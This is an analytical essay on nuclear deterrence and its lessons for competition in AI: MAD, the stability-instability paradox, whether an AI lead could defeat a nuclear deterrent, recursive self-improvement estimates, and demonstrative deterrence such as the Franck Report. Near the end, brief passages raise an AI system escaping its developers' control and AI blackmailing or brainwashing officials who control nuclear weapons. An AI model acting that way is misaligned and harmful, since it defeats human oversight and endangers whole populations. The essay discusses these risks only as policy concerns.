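The political scientist John Mueller disagreed that nuclear weapons had created the long peace. He thought the memory of the Second World War and the destructiveness of modern conventional weapons would have kept the superpowers from fighting anyway, and compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from the fifth floor and the fiftieth. Jervis answered that the Second World War destroyed the regimes that started it but not the Allies, and that most people in the defeated countries survived. A state with conventional weapons can also hope for a quick, easy win, as Germany achieved in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967. Nuclear war could destroy both sides in days or hours, before either had time to reconsider. Mueller may be right that neither superpower much wanted another great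 war, but his argument doesn't address the prospect of an easy victory, which has tempted even cautious governments.

### Where the old ideal breaks down

Sun Tzu's method of winning without fighting requires an opponent who can be disarmed. A surrounded army that has given up its weapons can do no more harm, but a nuclear state that has lost every tank and ship can still destroy the winner's cities, so defeat in the field cannot force it to surrender. Attacking its means of retaliation can make matters worse, because leaders who believe that a rival will soon be able to destroy their missiles have a reason to fire first. Sun Tzu's advice to balk the enemy's plans is therefore dangerous when the plan is to retaliate.

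Nuclear weapons also changed how deception works. A general can pretend to be weak to draw the enemy into a battle the general can win, but a nuclear state that does this invites the attack it wants to prevent. Its rival must know roughly what its forces can do, though not where its submarines are, because hiding them keeps them safe. A state can also pretend to be strong, but its rival may respond by building more weapons. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that his country had barely begun to build, and American fears of a "missile gap" then helped produce a much larger American missile force.

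Under MAD, even a defensive advantage can make its owner less safe. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is almost useless against an attack with all 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900, the shield can stop the remaining 100. The rival may take the shield as a sign that its owner is preparing to strike first, and respond by building more missiles or keeping them on higher alert.

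In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such shields to two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Both governments thus agreed to leave most of their own people open to attack. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against states with small arsenals. Glaser accepts that defending against such states is a different question. A state that cannot destroy the United States is not in MAD with it, so the argument against shields does not carry over directly.

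### What survives

Knowing the enemy matters at least as much as it did before nuclear weapons, because a deterrent threat works only through the rival's beliefs. Jervis points out that deterrence in the Cold War depended on what Soviet leaders thought would happen, not on what American planners found convincing. American analysts disagreed sharply about whether Soviet leaders accepted MAD. Sun Tzu's commander needs to know when the enemy is unprepared, but a government trying to deter a rival needs to know what the rival's leaders value and how they are likely to interpret a warning.

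A state can still shape its rival's options. In July 1961 President Kennedy read a paper Schelling had written for him on the crisis over West Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside Communist territory and which Western troops could not have held. Schelling argued that if the fighting went badly, the United States should use nuclear weapons to raise the risk of general war, choosing targets for the message they would send to Soviet leaders. Those leaders would then have to stop or risk a war that neither side wanted. Clausewitz's detachment on the line of retreat likewise leaves the enemy only bad options. But Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a limited strike for the start of an all-out one and launched everything they had. An aide noted that the paper made a "deep impression" on Kennedy, but no president has followed its advice.

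Alliances also remain a target, because a rival can gain without fighting by destroying allies' trust in each other. The French president Charles de Gaulle thought West Berlin had little material importance, but he expected a Western retreat there to change how Europeans saw the American promise to defend them.

Nuclear rivals can still fight limited wars. Glenn Snyder's stability-instability paradox, described in 1965, is that a conventional war is safer to start when it is less likely to become nuclear. Let g be what a state expects to gain from a limited war, L its loss in an all-out nuclear war, and q the chance that the limited war leads to the nuclear one. Roughly, the state gains by attacking only if g is greater than q × L. If g is 1 and L is 1,000, a risk of one in 1,000 cancels the gain. If q is zero, nuclear weapons don't affect the decision to attack.

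Some Cold War analysts reasoned as if q were zero and concluded that the United States needed nuclear superiority or a much larger conventional army in Europe. Jervis objected that the risk never falls to zero, since accidents and limited nuclear strikes are always possible, and that even a small risk of an enormous loss is a strong deterrent. Glaser agrees with most of this but thinks Jervis undervalued conventional forces.

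Some historical evidence supports both the paradox and Jervis's objection to its extreme form. The Soviet Union and China both had nuclear weapons when their troops fought on their border in 1969, but the clashes stayed small. Some scholars say that Pakistan has provoked India more often since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, while others reply that Pakistan has gained nothing in the disputed territory of Kashmir.

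### The case that nuclear powers never stopped seeking advantage

If Jervis was right, nuclear states should have settled for modest forces that could survive an attack and strike back. But Tannenwald, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that successive American governments sought nuclear superiority, missile defences and plans for limited nuclear war. Much of this effort went into counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

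Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the second strike is less secure than Jervis believed, because new technology makes hidden weapons easier to find and destroy. They accept that rich countries can keep their forces safe, but only with considerable cost and effort, so they expect more intense arms competition than Jervis did. Brendan Green argues that the Cold War balance was more delicate than Jervis thought. He and Austin Long showed that the United States tracked Soviet nuclear forces better than scholars had known. Long asks why the Soviet Union felt so insecure in the 1980s when it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. A vulnerable second strike would help explain this.

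Jervis conceded that he had been wrong to assume both superpowers could easily keep their retaliatory forces safe, since Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean and the Soviet warning system was weak. He had also underestimated how strongly American leaders hoped to escape MAD. But he maintained that in crises both sides acted as though all-out war would be a disaster without a winner. The critics' evidence comes mostly from what states built and planned, and his from how leaders behaved when war seemed possible. The two findings are compatible, because a government can spend heavily in the hope of gaining an advantage and still be unwilling to risk its cities in a war.

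Glaser adds that the critics' evidence does not mean a state must seek the ability to disarm its rival, since the state can compete to protect its own ability to retaliate without threatening its rival's. In another *Book Review Roundtable*, on Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, Scott Sagan suggests that some counterforce capabilities might even unintentionally make nuclear operations more stable.

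The end of the Cold War complicates the claim that nuclear weapons made victory impossible. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it still had thousands of nuclear warheads, and the United States got much of what it wanted without a direct war. Secure nuclear forces can protect a state from invasion, but not from economic decline or secession. Historians disagree about how much American military pressure contributed to the outcome, compared with the failing Soviet economy and Mikhail Gorbachev's choices.

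### Weishe, the Chinese word for deterrence

Chinese military writing uses *weishe*, the usual translation of "deterrence," to cover both deterrence and compellence. The word combines a character for might with one for frightening someone into submission. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by scholars at China's Academy of Military Science that appeared in English in 2005, gives *weishe* two functions: dissuading an opponent from doing something and persuading it to do something. Schelling would call the second compellence. Dean Cheng, an American analyst of Chinese doctrine, has therefore argued that *weishe* is closer to coercion than to deterrence in the Western sense.

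China's missile launches near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 show why the difference matters. Beijing wanted to stop Taiwan from moving towards independence, and also to make its president give up his ongoing campaign for international recognition. In Schelling's terms, the first aim was deterrence and the second was compellence, but the word *weishe* covers both.

Vocabulary is weak evidence of what a government will do. China kept a small nuclear force for decades and has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which would be an odd policy for a state that meant to compel others with them. American practice also mixes deterrence and compellence. The main risk is in translation. If a Chinese official describes a new AI system as a means of *weishe*, an American reader may see a request to be left alone and miss a demand, such as one that Washington lift its controls on chips.

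### What analysts carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a survey of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, finds that proposals on catastrophic AI risks and international security rely heavily on nuclear models. The best-known proposal borrowed from deterrence is MAIM, which replaces MAD's threat of destruction with a threat of sabotage. Seth Baum and colleagues suggest instead that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to Brodie, because the threat protects what each side already has. Nuclear-armed states can also still retaliate with nuclear weapons, unless AI lets one disarm another.

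Most of the historical lessons in the survey are warnings, and several concern secrecy and advantage. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, and concludes that a leading AI developer cannot count on secrecy to give it time for safety research just before it builds a powerful system. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs. Sun Tzu's advice to hide one's strength therefore has a drawback in AI even when the secret is kept, since a rival that cannot see how far ahead the leader is may assume the worst.

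The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to likewise reject AI agreements that would lock in one country's advantage.

Other proposals would control what a rival needs to build AI, treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would share the benefits of AI among members that regulate its development and limit non-members' access to chips. The name comes from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", but the method also resembles Sun Tzu's preference for attacking plans and alliances, because it influences which states join together and what outsiders can attempt. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect,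 and nuclear technology has no close parallel to releasing a trained model's weights.

Hatz reports that many of the 43 works acknowledge further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies build most of it, and it changes much faster than the institutions that might control it. No event has produced a shared fear of AI like the one that followed Hiroshima. She argues that the analogy is still useful because it supplies concepts, helps identify what will fail and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but a concept like MAD applies only under certain conditions. Nobody has shown what the AI equivalent of a secure second strike would be, or how a rival could tell that a state had one.

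Boudreaux and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In their account, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in keeping the weapons from other countries. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

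## Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

A nuclear-armed state can hold off a much stronger rival as long as it can retaliate after an attack. A lead in AI would give its holder a decisive advantage if it took that protection away and let the holder dominate even rivals with nuclear weapons. People who expect this rely on four claims:

1. A small lead grows into a large one through intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.
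2. The leader uses its much stronger AI to build new weapons.
3. Those weapons defeat or bypass a nuclear deterrent.
4. The leader can use them before its rivals catch up or adapt.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of a decisive advantage is about 6 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). These odds are only an illustration of how someone can find every claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

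### Whether a small lead would grow by itself

AI companies already use their own models to build the next ones. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

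Claude is weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had a separate copy of Claude judge whether the researcher or Mythos Preview had the better idea for the next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64 percent of the time, but the comparison favours the model because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had turned out badly.

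In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where people play no part. At level 4 Claude "leads": it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did not reach level 5 in any area. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky. The index also does not show how fast the models are improving. Claude could lead much more of the work without speeding up progress if people still had to do the slowest parts.

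The best public evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from August to October 2026, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup. It attributes about 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI, but calls that figure very uncertain.

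METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

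A faster pace does not mean that a lead will grow by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when it would. Algorithmic efficiency, A, triples when developers need only a third of the computing power to train an equally capable model. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements, but each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. Let E be the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when A rises by 1 percent, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. If E is below 1, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. If E is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

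The same threshold determines whether a lead shrinks or grows. If E is constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E − 1). Suppose a leader has twice its rival's algorithmic efficiency and the same staff and chips. If E is 0.5, the leader's growth rate is 0.71 times the rival's, so the rival gradually closes the gap. If E is 1.5, the leader's growth rate is 1.41 times the rival's, and the gap widens until something else, such as a shortage of data, slows the leader.

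To estimate whether AI has crossed the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

- Algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, which gives a return to research of about 1.
- Each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of A adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so tripling A adds about 7 points.
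- The remaining number, x, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index.

The condition is therefore 1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x must be above about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must then make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and according to the paper, even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

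On this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. But the 9 percent gain per point is an average, and the paper expects the gain to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the gain per point would already have reached the threshold. METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed is compatible with being on either side of the threshold. Below it, AI can still make research much faster, but the pace will slow again if the supply of chips and researchers stops growing.

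A lead can also grow without intelligence recursion. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead, the average gap Epoch AI found between US and Chinese models, and then doubles its pace of improvement while its rival's stays the same. After a year, the lead is 19 months, measured at the old pace. The US laboratories' much larger supply of chips could sustain such a lead even if E stays below 1. But Chinese developers also use AI in their research, and distillation would still help them catch up.

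### From stronger AI to new weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, describes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, though their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome those deterrents and decide its rivals' fate.

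*Superintelligence Strategy* gives three examples of subnuclear weapons: a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and next-generation drones. For a strategic monopoly, it suggests AI that makes the ocean "transparent" by revealing where nuclear submarines are, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any retaliatory strike. It also expects weapons that nobody has yet thought of, since superintelligence would speed up all military research. The paper suggests that a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

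The examples show what a decisive weapon might do, but not that AI could produce one. Some are also much closer to being possible than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in narrow tasks that computers can easily check, such as software development and mathematics. Cyberweapons fit this pattern, because an AI system can test an attack thousands of times on a copy of the target's software. Tracking submarines, by contrast, requires sensors in the sea, data that only those sensors can collect, and years of trials. The weapons AI is likely to improve first are therefore mostly ones that leave a nuclear deterrent in place.

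James Fearon adds that a design is still far from a weapon. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he imagines an AI system that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. Someone would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small production decisions and get an army to change how it fights. The people involved have conflicting interests and do not share everything they know. Fearon thinks the greatest military gains may go to whichever state best reorganises its defence industry, and that this depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

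### Whether those weapons could defeat a nuclear deterrent

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need a first strike that destroys almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops almost all the weapons the rival launches. Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to provide either.

A disarming strike would have to hit several submarines at the same moment, along with mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons. Thousands of separate steps would have to go right, and nobody can test the whole operation in advance. If a strike required 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole strike would work 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it would work 90 percent of the time. Real plans include backups, so the true odds might be better, but the attacker would still have to know how reliable each step would be under conditions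 that have never occurred. AI could improve the attacker's simulations, but nobody could check their assumptions against a real case.

The defender can also make its weapons harder to find. It can build decoys, or move its launchers according to private coin tosses, which no computer can predict. It can keep submarines in lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy ships cannot follow. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that a computer, however advanced, might be unable to combine data from many sensors in time to find every weapon.

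A cyberattack could try to disable the systems that control nuclear weapons without destroying the weapons. Fearon argues that a state can disconnect these systems from outside networks more rigorously than it does now, and can protect its radio messages with random codes printed on paper. An attack on communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to bomb the defender or overthrow its government before the defender recovered.

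Missile defence faces similar problems, because a defender that can stop ordinary missiles gives its rival a reason to use something else. Some newer missiles can change course unpredictably, and adding decoys is cheap. A state can also avoid missiles altogether. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

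A deterrent that can survive an attack protects even a weak state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. American military superiority has also not persuaded North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match that the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Dominance below the nuclear level is therefore of limited use against a nuclear power. A leader with a crippling cyberweapon might get its way on an issue its rival cares little about, but the rival could answer with nuclear threats if the issue were vital to it. The leader would be much freer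 to act against countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He says he doesn't know what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officials who control nuclear weapons, although he adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. His argument also covers only nuclear forces that a state has built and deployed to survive an attack. A state with fewer weapons, or one that responds slowly, could become vulnerable for a time. The defender has one advantage, because it can produce decoys and printed codes faster than an attacker can build a worldwide system for finding submarines.

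He also objects to arguments that credit superintelligence with any ability the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, no defence could ever be good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. Racing would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This objection applies less to the specific weapons in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which analysts can examine one by one.

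### How suddenly a lead could arrive

Rivals would have little time to respond if the leader's capabilities grew very quickly. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not expect such rapid growth. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. He considers fields such as biology and strategic decision-making too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate gains. He also expects researchers to need new methods beyond today's language models, which would lead developers along different paths. If he is right, no single moment would give one state power over the rest, and rivals would have time to see each new threat and adapt.

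If Mazarr is right, the leader might be far ahead in cyber operations but barely ahead in detecting submarines, so its rivals would keep their nuclear deterrent. The evidence that AI is improving fastest at easily checked tasks supports this part of his argument.

His claim about speed is less secure, because many small steps can follow one another quickly. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, progress slows on its own while E is below 1 and speeds up once E passes 1, with no sudden jump at that point. A government that watched only for a sudden breakthrough could miss the change. *When AI Builds AI*, by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

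Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Researchers who doubt that progress will be sudden point out that experiments need chips as well as ideas, and that AI systems may use up the easy improvements first. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no major obstacle that would halt Anthropic's progress within a year, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in the conclusion.

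Even a sudden jump in AI capability would not immediately produce weapons, since factories would still need time to build them and armies would need time to field them. Weapons that consist mostly of software pose the greatest danger, because a rival might have only weeks to fix its computer systems, whereas it would probably have years to respond to a new missile defence. Mazarr says he would think differently if the path to superintelligence turned out to have a single threshold beyond which one side faced strategic defeat.

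### When believing in a decisive lead is enough

A government may attack because it believes its rival's lead will be decisive, whether or not the belief is true. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on how fast AI advances than on what national leaders expect from it. He focuses mainly on preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Leaders who thought falling behind would threaten their state's survival might attack even if the feared weapon could never work. A state that was ahead might also attack to protect its lead.

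Fearon's bargaining model shows that even a weak belief that a rival's lead would be decisive may be enough to make a state attack or sabotage it. Suppose that state A would win a war today with probability 0.6 and would have no chance if its rival B gained a decisive advantage. If A's leaders believe this will happen with probability b, they expect their chance of winning to fall by 0.6 × b, whether or not B's lead would really be decisive. With combined war costs of 0.25, as in the earlier example, A would attack only if b were above about 42 percent. If A could instead use covert sabotage with combined costs of only 0.03, b would have to be above just 5 percent. Giving even odds to each of the four claims would be enough to put b above that threshold.

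People have considered preventive attacks on new weapons before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the rival went on to build its arsenal. The fear behind these proposals had some basis, since nuclear weapons did change what the Soviet Union and China could do. But neither gained the power to dominate the United States, and accepting their arsenals probably did far less harm than a war would have.

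Secrecy makes false beliefs about AI more likely. A Chinese official can read that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but the evidence needed to interpret this claim is redacted. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for withholding it, but the official has to guess how much faster progress might become. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the main danger is a long period of such uncertainty, in which each side could misjudge the other's capabilities and intentions.

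Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy the results. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. Mazarr found that most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Those views could change if American developers convinced Beijing that their systems were about to improve themselves without human help.

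### What follows for deterrence and competition

If a lead in AI can be decisive, deterrence can restrain the leader only until it gains such a lead, because by definition its rivals could then no longer carry out a threat to retaliate. The rivals would have to act while the leader's advantage was still small and the evidence still unclear. Because of the commitment problem, they could not rely on the leader to show restraint later. Racing would also look attractive, since the winner would no longer have to bargain with anyone.

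If a lead in AI is not decisive, a state that comes second may lose markets, influence and perhaps a local war over territory that matters less to it than to its rival. It would still be safe from conquest and could catch up later. Bombing a rival's data centres would risk a war to prevent a loss the state could survive. Cutting safety tests to finish a few months earlier would also make little sense, because the reward would be temporary. Fearon concludes that governments have less reason to take costly or extreme measures out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first.

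Some reasons to interfere with a rival's AI would remain. A system that escaped its developers' control could harm other countries even if the developers had no military advantage. Fearon worries more about AI helping individuals or small groups make deadly pathogens than about one great power dominating another. But the United States and China would both want to prevent this use of AI, so it is a better reason for cooperation than for sabotage.

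Governments will have to act before they know whether a lead in AI could be decisive. Strengthening their ability to retaliate is worthwhile either way, because it makes a decisive lead harder to achieve and gives leaders less reason to attack out of fear of one. The safest measures, such as better-hidden submarines and stricter separation from outside networks, neither threaten the rival nor make an accident more likely. Fearon also mentions missiles that need no contact after launch. These would resist hacking, but nobody could recall them after a mistake.

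## Showing a capability in order to deter

A state that is ahead of its rivals in some capability can keep it secret or let them see it. Demonstrative deterrence means showing a rival a capability, without using it on them, to persuade them not to act. For example, a government might let foreign officials watch its AI break into a test network, hoping they would then leave its own networks alone.

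Showing a capability takes far fewer resources than fighting and does not require an ultimatum. But the rival learns what it has to defend against, and perhaps what it should copy.

### Threats, warnings and advertisements

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a statement that, if the other side fails to comply, one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do. He suggests the word "warning" for a statement of what one would have reason to do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because calling them suits him. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may doubt that he means it.

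A warning needs no commitment, but the listener still has to believe it. Schelling gives the example of a prisoner tortured for secrets he does not know, who can tell his captors the truth but cannot prove it. Schelling therefore thinks that actions provide a kind of evidence that talk does not, because actions can involve sacrifice or risk.

The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Schelling's definition by pointing out that someone can make a threat while secretly hoping that the victim will resist. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats, suggests reconciling the two views by requiring only that the threatener appear reluctant, since a target who thinks the punishment is coming anyway has no reason to comply.

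A demonstration shows what a state can do, but the rival has to guess what would make the state do it. It becomes a threat or a warning only through what the state says about it. Suppose a government shows its AI shutting down a copy of a power grid. If the government says it will do the same to the rival's grid if the rival steals its model weights, it has made a threat, because carrying it out might start a wider conflict that the government would rather avoid. If it says only that it will defend its own grid against attack, it has given a warning. If it says nothing, the rival may misjudge which acts are dangerous, or conclude that an attack is coming whatever it does.

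AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation* recommends warning a rival in an AI arms race that continued racing risks destroying both nations, because a warning may be more credible and less provocative than a threat. This could work if the danger is real and the rival can check the evidence. But the rival has good reason to doubt the warning if the government giving it is racing as fast as it can.

Publicity for customers and investors can look like demonstrative deterrence, since both involve showing off a strong system. But an advertiser isn't trying to prevent a particular act by a rival, and usually gains if people overestimate the product. Rivals know this and discount what companies claim. In International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, the former NATO official E.J. Herold said that firms want to reveal whatever helps sales. He added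 that, in his experience, companies that sell to governments usually take secrecy as seriously as their clients do.

Impressive displays can also mislead. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks, where they were visible. American designers put their better missiles inside the hull, so their stronger ships looked weaker.

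### The Franck Report

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory proposed that the United States demonstrate the atomic bomb to the world before using it in war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) recommended doing this in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance. The United States could then tell the world that it had the weapon, had not used it in war, and was ready to give it up if others accepted international control.

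This proposal differs from ordinary deterrence because Franck and colleagues wanted to win trust. They argued that if a country secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it, it would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted such weapons abolished. They accepted that the United States might use the bomb on Japan after the demonstration if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a certain area. In that case, the demonstration would have both reassured the Soviet Union and helped to coerce Japan.

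Officials had already discussed a demonstration for Japan. At a meeting on 31 May, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested that one might persuade the Japanese to surrender. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the group rejected the idea for four reasons:

- The bomb might not explode.
- The Japanese might move American prisoners of war to the site.
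- They might shoot down the plane.
- The weapon would lose its shock value.

Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, sent the Franck Report to Washington with a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save, and that without its use in war the world would have no adequate warning of what it could do (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). On 16 June 1945, he and three other physicists told the government that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1945). But they wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it.

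Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the physicists judged a demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender, whereas the Franck Report had proposed one mainly to make arms control possible.

Von Hippel and Yoshida also consider how the atomic bomb might have been demonstrated to Japan. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, could have avoided damage on land. But the fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb dropped on a forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been visible from the city and would have flattened trees over an area 3 kilometres wide. They think this might have affected Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of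 two distant cities.

Even the real bombings did not convince everyone. The Japanese army's leaders received an accurate report of the damage at Hiroshima from within the army, but they reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion could have come from a conventional bomb. A demonstration needs to reach the people who make the decisions, in a form that their subordinates cannot easily explain away.

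Franck and colleagues also argued that if international control was impossible, the United States should hide the bomb for as long as it could. They expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. Without a demonstration, rivals would have to start "on the basis of guesswork", not knowing whether a bomb would work. A later edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), includes the objections that Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen, and that other countries might soon learn about the project anyway, in which case silence would gain little time and create more mistrust.

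The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, roughly when Franck and colleagues had predicted that rivals would catch up. But Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had been passing information to Moscow since before Hiroshima, so keeping the bomb hidden would probably have gained less time than the scientists hoped.

### Conceal or reveal

A tank still works when the enemy knows about it, but some capabilities stop working once the enemy learns of them, because they depend on a weakness that the enemy can fix. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) compares the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if America attacks, but has not yet told anyone. The machine could not deter an attack because America did not know about it.

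A state can announce a secret capability, but the rival will probably not believe it. A demonstration is more convincing but also helps the rival find the weakness. Green and Long suggest that a government deciding what to reveal should ask whether it has other ways to achieve the same effect and how easily the rival could respond.

During the Cold War, the United States concealed some capabilities and revealed others. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, it had a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with the Soviet command system, including its control over nuclear forces. The programme was valuable and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness quite easily, so Washington kept quiet. In 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet radio messages about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. It had other ways to listen, and changing procedures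 would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet air defence forces. Revealing the intercepts also showed that Moscow had lied.

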